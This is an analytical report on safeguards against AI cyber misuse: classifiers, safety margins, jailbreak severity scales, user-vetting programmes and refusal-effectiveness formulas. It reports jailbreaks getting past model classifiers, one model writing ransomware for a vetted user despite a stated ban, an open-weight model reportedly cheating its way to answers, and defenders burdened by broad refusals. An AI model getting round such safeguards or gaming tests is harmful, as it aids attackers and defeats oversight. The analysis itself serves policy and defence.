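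The classes are based mainly on activity, like a content rule. They also depend partly on the target, since the high-risk class includes security assessments of industrial controls, the core of telephone networks and the systems that banks use to move money. Jones and colleagues' four sectors do not include the telephone or banking systems. Stated intent does not appear to affect the classes, though Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful high-risk requests differ only in who is doing the work and with what permission.

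Whether Fable 5 may search for a flaw depends on how much its help would add to what attackers can already do. It may look for flaws that other widely available models could also find, because defenders benefit and attackers gain little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic aims to block searches for very complex flaws, which normally only top experts can identify.

This division is sound in principle but hard to apply. When a programmer asks for a check of 10,000 lines of code, the flaws in it haven't been identified yet, so a classifier that screens the request can't take them into account. No one can tell whether other models would have found a flaw until the search is done, and perhaps not until someone has run those models on the same code. A classifier can screen the answer as well as the request, but it would still have to estimate how difficult the flaw was to find. Some flaws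 also move from the high-risk class to the low-risk one when a competitor releases a better model.

Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits because attackers can sometimes build them from public reports or patches, which describe or fix flaws that are already known. Fable 5's rules therefore address both worries in the dispute. The block on exploits limits what an attacker can do with a patch, and the limit on searching for flaws restricts the discovery of new ones. The rules treat patch management and questions about past vulnerabilities as benign, so someone might well get an explanation of what a patch fixed and be refused only when they ask for the exploit.

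The list does not mention proofs of concept, such as an input that crashes a program. Such an input could count as part of finding a flaw or as the beginning of an exploit, and experts in the CyberDualEval study often disagreed about these cases. Because of the omission, users can't predict what the classifiers will do with a wide range of requests.

### The margin and the weaker model

A classifier is never certain, so its developer has to decide how much doubt to accept. Suppose it scores each request from 0 to 100 for how dangerous the request appears. If it blocks everything above 50, it will miss some dangerous requests that score 40. Lowering the limit to 20 catches those, but also blocks every innocent request that scores between 20 and 50. Those innocent requests make up the safety margin, which Anthropic made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

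The margin also makes some jailbreaks less harmful. Someone who finds a minor way around the classifiers may get answers only to requests within the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. Anthropic distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous activity, and from universal ones, which unlock a whole range. It had found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June 2026, but it does not expect any model to be completely resistant.

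Anthropic chose Claude Opus 4.8 as the weaker model that answers blocked requests. This follows from the uplift argument, because an attacker then gets only the help an already available model would provide. That can still be a lot of help, since Opus 4.8 fulfilled some of the risky requests in CyberDualEval even with its safeguards on.

The fallback may help defenders less than hoped. Opus 4.8 refused nearly all the lower-risk proofs of concept in the same study, so a defender who wants a harmless demonstration of a crash would probably get two refusals instead of one. The fallback helps most when Fable 5's classifiers wrongly flag ordinary programming work.

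### The dispute of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. Only a small number of Glasswing partners received Mythos 5. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not immediately check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

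The order followed the Amazon researchers' report of a jailbreak. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique, and said the results were a few minor vulnerabilities that were already public and that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

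Anthropic then spent two weeks examining the report with the government and Amazon. Its tests supported its first impression, since Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had enabled nothing beyond routine defensive work.

Anthropic had a strong interest in that conclusion, and it did not report how many attempts the weaker models needed or how much code they had to search. But even the small Haiku 4.5 could write the one exploit demonstrated in the report, which makes it hard to argue that Fable 5 had given anybody a new capability. The government also left Anthropic's other models available throughout those weeks, so an attacker could still have used Opus 4.8 to find the vulnerabilities in the report.

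The demonstration is the weakest point in Anthropic's case. Its own list puts exploit development in the high-risk class, which Fable 5 is supposed to block whether or not other models can do the same work. The company could reply that the code only proved the flaw existed, but the list does not define how such a proof differs from an exploit.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Moussouris of Luta Security, to whom Anthropic had shown the Amazon report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Many users had complained that the safeguards were too broad, and Anthropic's statement of 12 June cites these complaints as evidence that the safeguards were strong. The complaints are better evidence of the burden on users than of the safeguards' strength, because a classifier that blocked requests at random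 would also draw many complaints.

The government allowed a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after Anthropic added the new classifier. Anthropic reports that the center considered both extraordinarily strong. If so, the original safeguards were already good when the government acted, and the new classifier mainly strengthened them further.

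Blocking a wide margin of harmless requests can make a model look less secure, because every way of getting the model to answer one of them counts as a jailbreak. The number of jailbreaks is therefore a bad measure of the danger, and in June the government and Anthropic had not agreed on an alternative.

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic has since proposed a common score for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and has promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. The draft scale runs from 0 to 4 and is based on how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could learn of it. If the attacker gains nothing over existing tools, the score is 0 regardless of the other factors. The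 Amazon technique would apparently have scored 0, or close to it, if Anthropic's tests are right.

The draft lets reviewers raise a jailbreak's score if it exposes a single new vulnerability that is serious, hard to find and in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow and unreliable. It makes no similar exception for known flaws, although a narrow jailbreak that reliably turned newly released patches into exploits could do at least as much damage. Such a jailbreak might still score highly on the ordinary questions, because few attackers can do that work without a model.

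### OpenAI's thresholds

Anthropic's classes apply to requests, while OpenAI also rates whole models to determine which safeguards each needs before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines the ratings. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra in September, it still used the 2025 definition of its highest cybersecurity level.

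OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". A model can do this by automating whole attacks on targets with reasonable defences, or by automatically finding and exploiting flaws that would be useful in real operations. High-rated models need strong safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases them.

A model is "Critical" if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working exploits for them. It is also "Critical" if it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a general goal. The framework requires OpenAI to stop developing such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

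New exploits are central to the Critical threshold but not to High. A model could reach High by running ordinary attacks on a large scale, without finding an unknown flaw, and OpenAI's stated concern at that level is a larger volume of existing kinds of attack. Automated attacks like those of GTG-1002 or exploit_agent fit this description, although neither proves that the underlying model met the threshold. Even the Critical condition that doesn't mention zero-days requires a novel strategy. OpenAI explains that novel operations are generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce.

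In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI describes High in terms that give new exploits more weight than its framework does. There, High covers models that can develop working zero-day exploits for use over a network against well-defended systems, or that can meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A model that only mass-produced exploits from patches would seem to meet the framework's definition more easily than the post's.

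OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, ranks known exploits below new vulnerabilities even more clearly. Its lowest tier covers both help equivalent to public resources and technical assistance with "known attack methodologies", including requests for documented exploits. The middle tier closely follows the definition of High, and the top tier repeats the definition of Critical.

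The ranking makes sense for a company that wants to know what its model adds, but it does not measure damage. WannaCry's makers used a published exploit and a known method of spreading, so help with the exploit would have belonged in the lowest tier. The two documents also define severe harm very differently. The *Preparedness Framework* defines it as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. NotPetya, the most expensive of the six attacks described earlier, cost a little over $10 billion, far below that threshold. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. NotPetya's losses were about ten times that, and it used an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had patched months before. Someone who adopts the higher threshold has to reason about attacks that have never happened,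 and will naturally think more about new capabilities than about past attacks.

A forum post from April 2025, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, criticized both thresholds when OpenAI published them. It called the High threshold vague and objected to basing it on automation, since a model might make human attackers far more effective long before it could replace them. APT45's CVE work with AI may be an example. The post also considered the Critical threshold extremely high, but GPT-6 Astra reached it less than a year and a half later.

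On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for the model. It paused work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and by 1 September it had enough evidence to confirm the rating. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had used 18 of 41 flaws to run its own code. The new model also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI announced the model's release on 3 September in its *Safety overview* (2026).

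Known and new flaws are hard to keep apart in practice. OpenAI worried that the model's training data might have included information about the ExploitBench flaws, so it asked the model to exploit 20 more recent public flaws in the same browser engine. During this test, the model found two flaws that nobody had reported and used them in its attack. A rule that sorted requests by whether they concern a known flaw would have classified this request as concerning known flaws.

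OpenAI requires the safeguards for a Critical model to stop attackers from developing exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems and from running complete attacks on hardened targets. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, not counting the separate classifiers. The company expected its safeguards to hinder defenders more at launch than it ultimately wants. Its blanket refusal of proofs of concept and exploits in CyberDualEval is an example, since most of the flaws in the test were already public.

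## Verifying users and watching activity across requests

OpenAI's blanket refusal of exploit requests also turns away people whose job is to write exploits. Reading their requests more carefully would not help much, because the text doesn't show who sent it, whether the target's owner agreed to a test, or what the same person asked for before. Developers now try to find out some of this outside the conversation by vetting security professionals in advance, with relaxed safeguards for those who pass, and by recording account activity so they can judge many requests together.

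### Anthropic's three levels of access

Paying Claude customers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three levels since October 2026. Users can review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts without joining.

| Level | Work it allows | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming reported flaws | Individuals and organisations | No default limit | Two days |
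| Red Team Access | Penetration tests, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Tests of critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

Individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations supply their legal name, address and registration number, and everyone describes the work they want to do. For Red Team Access, Anthropic also wants evidence that the applicant already attacks systems professionally. A testing firm can offer, for example, a recognised accreditation or a recent CVE credit. A company's in-house team must show that the company runs a serious security programme and provide professional certificates, published research or a redacted test report. Applicants for Specialized Access must explain what they cannot do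 with Red Team Access, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

A CVE credit is weaker evidence of skill now that an untrained reporter has earned one with free AI models. It still shows that the firm has reported a flaw at least once, which is closer to what Anthropic needs to know.

Permission is harder to establish than identity. In-house and government teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this is a promise about future tests. When a vetted tester later gives Claude a server's address, Claude still can't verify that the owner agreed. Anthropic narrows the problem by limiting approval to work on the organisation's own systems and to independent bug hunting. A firm that tests its clients' networks needs a separate approval.

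At every level, Anthropic prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, attacks that knock services offline, physical damage, extortion and election interference. It also prohibits any request with a stated malicious purpose.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI divides its programme, Daybreak, into Blue and Red. Daybreak Blue covers roughly the same defensive work as Anthropic's Defense Access. Daybreak Red covers penetration tests and exploit development, is open only to organisations, and includes models that OpenAI built for security work. In OpenAI's coding app, approved users still have to switch on the relaxed safeguards, so a vetted engineer who is only repairing a web page keeps the ordinary ones.

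The two programmes differ most in what they offer a vetted individual. Defense Access includes Claude Mythos 5.2, the version of Anthropic's strongest model with lighter security safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards for Daybreak Blue users, so an independent researcher who asks for help with malware gets the same refusals as anyone else. In April the companies' positions were nearly reversed. Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to a few dozen organisations, while OpenAI was trying to make its security tools widely available to verified users, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

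### The comparison with banks

Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares these checks with the "know your customer" duties of banks. A bank has to verify who opens an account, learn what that customer normally does to spot unusual activity, and examine risky customers more closely. US law made banks liable for what malicious customers did with their money, even if the banks had chosen not to look. Helton, who does red-team work, can't tell whether AI companies are preparing for similar lawsuits or are simply worried about safety.

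The comparison works well for identity checks and for the extra scrutiny of offensive work, but less well for judging what activity is normal. Helton equates a blocked request with a bank noticing something unusual, but a bank compares customers with their own past, while a classifier that blocks exploits blocks them for everyone. A bank can also see where a payment goes and sometimes stop it. An AI company sees the exploit its model writes but usually not the server where somebody runs it, unless its own agent carries out the attack.

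Helton also found the vetting rather loose. Anthropic approved him within days in April 2026 and told him that ransomware remained off limits, but Claude Opus 4.7 still wrote ransomware for him. This was one person's trial of an early version of the programme, six months before the three levels existed, but it shows that vetting doesn't replace a working filter.

### Objections to vetting

Independent researchers lose the most, because neither company accepts individuals' applications for the level that covers exploit development, and a finished exploit is often what convinces a software maker that a flaw is serious. Researchers who publish under a pseudonym also have to reveal their identity to a company. The line between confirming a flaw and exploiting it is as unclear here as in Fable 5's classes. Anthropic's Defense Access covers "vulnerability triage and validation", which might include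 a proof of concept, while OpenAI assigns proof-of-concept exploits to Daybreak Red.

Vetted accounts are also targets for theft. Thieves already break into companies' cloud accounts to run AI models at the victim's expense, and an account with relaxed safeguards would be more valuable to them. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to sign in with strong methods that include a physical security key, and disables their passwords, so a leaked password like the one that let attackers into Colonial Pipeline's network would be useless. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned further measures to keep unauthorised people out. Anthropic requires organisations to replace their programs' digital keys at least every seven days, which limits how long a stolen key works. For Red Team Access, it also wants background checks and devices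 that the organisation controls. But organisations largely vouch for their own security, and none of these measures stops a dishonest employee who has passed every check.

The more political objection is that a few companies decide who counts as a defender. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page lists reasons for turning an organisation away, including its legal environment, the risk that a government could force it to hand over its access, and a customer base made up mainly of military, intelligence or police agencies. These worries are sensible, but an honest security firm can't do much about the country it works in. A power company in Europe may also see the US government's part in the Specialized Access reviews differently than one in Texas would. Outsiders have little information they can use to check the decisions. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI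 declined to name the first organisations that received GPT-6 Astra's full security abilities, and it regards sales to defenders as an important source of revenue.

A company that Anthropic rejects can apply again after seven days. This helps applicants who forgot a document, but Anthropic still judges whether its own first decision was right.

### An attack in pieces

Even perfect vetting would not show what someone's requests accomplish together. A break-in consists of many small tasks, most of which have ordinary uses. In the invented hospital attack, the gang might ask what a patch to the file-transfer server changed, how a certain backup tool copies a database, and how to move very large files between servers, all of which an administrator could also ask.

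The gang can ask everything in one conversation or spread its questions across several conversations, accounts or companies' models. A filter that reads one request at a time cannot connect the questions either way. Someone who reviews the whole account might notice that a dozen conversations concern the same hospital, that the questions follow the order of a break-in, or that requests arrive faster than anyone can type, as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign. If the gang uses several accounts, the developer has to link them before it can see the pattern.

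This accumulation matters because requests that reveal little individually can together justify a closer look at an account. Suppose one in 10,000 accounts that ask security questions belongs to an attacker, and one of these accounts sends ten requests, each twice as likely to come from an attacker as from a defender. After the first request, the chance that the account belongs to an attacker is only about 1 in 5,000. If the requests are independent evidence, the ten together multiply the odds by 2 to the power of 10, or 1,024, and the chance rises to about 1 in 11. That justifies having a person review the account, but hardly a ban, since about ten of every eleven such accounts would be innocent. If the attacker spread the requests over ten accounts, each would stay at about 1 in 5,000 until somebody linked them.

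Requests from the same account are not independent. A penetration tester who sends one suspicious request will probably send nine more, so ten of them are weaker evidence of an attack than the calculation suggests. Vetting makes monitoring more informative because, as more genuine testers register, an unregistered account that behaves like a tester's is less likely to be innocent.

Anthropic's researchers mapped a year of real misuse onto the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports patterns that challenge the assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques shows how dangerous they are. Both would be poor guides for scoring accounts in any case, since a busy penetration tester may use many techniques in a week.

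### What monitoring costs

Monitoring requires the developer to keep conversations. Anthropic makes retention a condition of its programme, although organisations with an existing exemption can avoid it. By default, Anthropic also has people review what the automated systems flag. OpenAI grants approval for Daybreak and exemption from retention separately.

For defenders, storing these conversations is a security risk as well as a privacy concern. A security team's conversations may describe unpatched flaws in its own products, which anyone who stole the records could exploit. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud systems they control, which would reduce that risk but make them responsible for protecting the data.

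Verification also delays access, which does the most harm to people who are already under attack. Even a quick review of two days is very slow for a hospital whose files are being encrypted. When Hugging Face needed help with its own break-in in July, it used open-weight models instead of waiting for permission. Reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the planned two weeks because of high demand, and customers who use Mythos through an outside cloud provider wait about another five business days after approval. Defenders therefore have to apply before an emergency, which small organisations without security staff are the least likely to do.

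Monitoring also detects misuse later than a filter, which can stop the first dangerous answer. A pattern becomes visible only after several requests, and by then the model has answered some of them. Anthropic noticed GTG-1002 when the group was already breaking into networks.

### Models that anyone can download

None of this works on a model that the attacker runs privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can remove its trained refusals, and nobody can ban a user, watch every copy or withdraw the model. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could monitor their customers as OpenAI and Anthropic do, but an attacker could avoid this by moving to private hardware.

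These open-weight models rarely refuse anyway. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, refused none of the offensive security tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the safeguards of its successor, GLM-5.3, in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but testers at Irregular got a similar result. GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios they gave it, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

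How much an attacker gains therefore depends on how good these open-weight models are. AISI compares each one with the earlier closed models it matches. Epoch AI does the same with its index of security benchmarks in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry). The latest comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, from December 2026.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models it matched | Delay |
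|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | The best closed models on Epoch AI's index | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro (weights published in November 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) on three new simulated networks | About 5 months |

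AISI had measured a delay of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the delay shrank before July and has stayed about the same since. Epoch AI's slightly longer figure may come from a different set of tests or a different starting point. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, count the months back from late October rather than from GLM-5.3's release in August.

A delay of a few months can also mean a big difference in ability. In July NIST, the US standards agency, reported that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the attack on The Last Ones, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. The delay included Mythos Preview's large jump in April. By November that level of skill was available for download too, although neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete AISI's hardest network.

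GLM-5.3's record at finding flaws is harder to interpret. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source code, the model often compared the code with the original version, which it remembered from training. This contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs that the testers examined. An attacker searching for an unknown flaw has no clean original to compare the code with, so these results may overstate the model's ability to find unknown flaws. Irregular has also seen closed models compare code with remembered originals.

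The evidence on exploiting flaws is clearer. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. The model built a web page that read a file from visitors' computers, and the attack worked against all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. In June, Mythos Preview's exploits from Firefox patches had worked only on the JavaScript engine by itself. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, went further within five months.

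The whole project cost more than $100,000, mostly for preparation that a real attacker would have to repeat or copy. Similar spending on Chrome produced no working attack. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla patched on 27 October.

### What five months are worth

Restricting the best models still has some value despite such progress, although Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it no longer matters much. The operator of exploit_agent used leading commercial models alongside local ones, which suggests that commercial models still offered something extra. But if a refusal only delays an attacker's access, its value depends on what defenders do in the meantime.

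OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period "a defender's window". Fasano and colleagues point to the flaws that Glasswing's partners found before comparable models reached attackers. But finding a flaw protects users only once the fix is on their machines. Suppose defenders with a new model need 30 days to find a flaw that older models miss, and the software's maintainers need two weeks to fix it, the average for serious flaws in Anthropic's open-source scan. Firefox now ships updates weekly, so most of its users could have the fix after about 51 days, some 100 days before an open-weight model with the same skill appears. A Linux fix that takes another 181 days to reach a Pixel phone would arrive after 225 days, about 75 days after that model appears. The fix would have been public for most of that time, so an attacker wouldn't need to search for the flaw.

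The delay recurs as long as closed models keep improving and open ones stay about five months behind. It lets defenders see early what the newest model can find, but only if they are allowed to use that model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe complained that defenders had been denied Mythos just as attackers gained open-weight models that could carry out long security tasks in private. He expects an underground market for access to such models, much like the existing trade in malware and stolen passwords. Anthropic has since opened Mythos to individuals who pass its checks, but not until October, about six months after the first selected organisations got Mythos Preview and two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 to everybody.

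## Calculating how much risk a refusal policy covers

An attacker refused by one model may get the same help from another model or a free download. The share of harm that a refusal policy prevents can therefore be much smaller than the share linked to the requests it refuses. A short formula separates these two shares, so people who disagree about known and new flaws can identify which number they dispute.

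### Coverage and prevention

Start with all the harm that cyberattacks will probably do in the coming year, and divide it among kinds of attack. Each kind then needs three estimates:

- *w* is its share of the expected harm.
- *c* is the share of that harm that comes from attacks whose requests the model refuses.
- *s* is the share of those refused attacks that go ahead with other tools.

The share of all harm that the policy prevents is the sum, over every kind of attack, of

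*w* × *c* × (1 − *s*)

The values in this example are invented, purely to illustrate the calculation.

| Kind of attack | *w* | *c* | *s* | Harm behind refused requests | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploits reused | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 36% | 3.6% |
| New exploits for patched flaws | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 16% | 8.0% |
| Unknown flaws | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 8% | 5.6% |
| Total | 1.0 | | | 60% | 17.2% |

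The policy refuses the requests behind 60% of the harm but prevents only about 17%. Most of the gap comes from reused exploits, which account for more than half of that 60%, because nine in ten of those attacks go ahead despite the refusal. A developer who reported only the 60% figure, though it is accurate, would mislead readers about how much harm the policy prevents.

*c* is easy to overestimate because tests measure the share of requests that a model refuses, while *c* is a share of harm after attackers have tried again. If a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and the attacker rewords it four times, the chance that the model refuses all five versions is 0.9 to the power of 5, or 59%, assuming the attempts are independent. Attacks planned without the model also lower *c*, because there is no request to refuse.

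The three kinds also leave out some attacks. A new attack chain like GTG-1002's would need its own row, probably with a low *c*, because each request looks ordinary. Attacks that exploit no flaw are missing too, so if exploits caused a third of all damage, preventing 17% of that third would reduce the total by less than 6%.

### The substitution argument

People who think refusals achieve little are usually thinking of *s*. They argue that if attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere, a developer should count only its own model's uplift. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates this uplift by having the developer estimate how much harm novices would do with its AI assistant and safeguards in place, then subtract the harm they would do without the assistant. Both estimates depend on how much time an attack would take and how many people would be willing to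 spend it.

The argument is strong for a reliable exploit that anyone can download. It is weaker when the substitute is slower or worse, like the untested public exploits that APT45 used AI to check. An attacker who waits five months for an open-weight model may find that some targets have installed the patch. Such attacks count only partly toward *s*, so *s* should measure how much of the harm still happens.

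The substitution argument can also keep *s* high if companies act on it. Suppose two companies offer equally good models and attackers can use either. If only one company refuses, nearly everyone it turns away goes to the other, and *s* is close to 1. Each company could conclude that its own refusals are pointless, even though *s* would fall if both refused. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a coordination problem and proposes common minimum thresholds for AI companies. Open-weight models limit how much such an agreement could achieve, because attackers could still use them if every company refused.

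### Which estimates change the ranking

In the example, refusals prevent the most harm from new exploits for patched flaws, less from unknown flaws and the least from reused exploits. The table shows how far each estimate would have to move, with the others unchanged, to alter that order. (When one kind's share of the harm changes, the other two keep their proportions to each other.)

| Kind of attack | Share of harm (*w*) | Share refused (*c*) | Share that goes ahead (*s*) |
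|---|---|---|---|
| Public exploits reused | First above 0.60 | Last even at 1.0 | First below 0.78 |
| New exploits for patched flaws | Loses first place below 0.32 | Loses first place below 0.28 | Loses first place above 0.65 |
| Unknown flaws | First above 0.26 | First above 0.57 | Ties for first at 0, last above 0.55 |

Reused exploits would stay in last place even if models recognised and refused every request for them, because that would prevent only 4% of all harm. Lowering *s* from 0.9 to 0.75 would put them first, because refusals would then stop one attack in four instead of one in ten. Someone who wants developers to concentrate on known exploits therefore has to show that refused attackers often give up, not just that their requests are easy to recognise.

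New exploits for patched flaws may not belong in first place. If unknown flaws account for 27% of the harm instead of 20%, they overtake patched flaws, and past records are far too imprecise to rule that out. Raising *s* to 0.7 for patched flaws and lowering it to 0.7 for reused exploits reverses the whole order.

A developer deciding where to add refusals needs to compare how much more harm they would prevent in each category. Raising *c* by ten percentage points would prevent another 2% of all harm for patched flaws, 1.4% for unknown flaws and 0.4% for reused exploits. Suppose the developer relied on markers alone, so that *c* stayed at 0.9 for reused exploits but fell to 0.1 for the other two kinds. The policy would still refuse the requests behind 42% of all harm, but it would prevent only 7% of all harm.

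### When attackers are rare

The formula leaves out the defenders whom a policy refuses by mistake. The number of these defenders per attacker depends heavily on how rare attackers are.

Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a classifier catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 95 of the 100 malicious ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones. About one in 106 of its 10,094 flags would be correct.

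Catching every malicious request would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, to one in 101. Reducing the false-flag rate to 0.1% would raise it to about one in 12. Using the original classifier where one request in 1,000 is malicious, for instance by screening only conversations about security, would have the same effect.

A classifier that is right once in 106 flags can still be useful. A request it flags is about 94 times as likely to be malicious as a random one, so a more careful check can focus on the flagged requests. If the second check had the same error rates, nearly half of the requests that both checks flagged would be malicious, and together they would still catch 90% of the malicious requests. That assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful because they will often misclassify the same dual-use requests.

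Whether to block on the first flag depends on what the mistakes cost. This classifier refuses about 105 innocent requests for every malicious one it catches. If *s* is 0.9, as in the example for reused exploits, it refuses about 1,050 innocent requests for every attack it prevents. At $20 of lost time per mistaken refusal, preventing one attack costs defenders about $21,000. That is a low price for stopping an attack that would have closed a hospital, but a high one if the attack would only have defaced an abandoned website. The $20 estimate is also far too low when the model refuses a defender who is responding to a break-in.

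### Published estimates of AI cyber risk

Several research groups published quantitative models of AI cyber risk in 2025 and 2026. The models multiply similar factors, but they mostly estimate how much harm AI could add rather than how much of that harm refusals would prevent.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), a pilot study from SaferAI, examined how much a language model would help a criminal group with one step of an attack, creating and installing malware. The researchers told cybersecurity experts that the group would succeed 25% of the time without a model. They then described the hardest task from a hacking benchmark that a hypothetical model could solve, and asked how likely the group would be to succeed with that model's help. The estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time and to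 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The experts had 15 minutes per task, including discussion. Only seven answered every question, and the researchers excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

SaferAI's larger study covered nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated the yearly damage in each as

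attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step works, so its chance of success is the product of the steps' success rates. Small improvements to each step therefore compound. An attack with ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds 35% of the time overall. If AI raised each step's success rate to 95%, the attack would succeed 60% of the time.

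Nine human experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware against small companies. They gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, discussed their answers, and then estimated again. Each person had to make about 50 estimates for that one scenario, so for the other eight scenarios the researchers had a Claude model play five different experts. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) proposes a similar shortcut because a proper expert panel takes months to organise.

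Using simulated experts instead of human ones changes the results considerably. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the humans predicted a much larger increase in risk, sometimes more than ten times larger. In two of the other scenarios, the simulated experts' figures implied that 2025 AI made attacks less harmful. Murray and colleagues think this is partly because the model predicted that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly because its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

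Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, concentrated on the worst kind of attack, worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. They divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class, they multiply the chance that it could launch such a worm by the chance that at least one member would want to. If the results are *p*₁ to *p*₅, the chance of at least one attack in a year is

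1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)(1 − *p*₄)(1 − *p*₅)

and multiplying this by the damage of an attack gives the expected loss. They compare a world without further AI progress with one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to find the necessary flaws and write the exploits within three months.

Eight experts and 13 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, answered the first survey in mid-2025. They estimated the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage during 2026, assuming that AI had reached this level and that anyone could download it without safeguards. The median estimate was 41% among experts, about 3.5 times their figure without further AI progress, and 15% among superforecasters, three times theirs.

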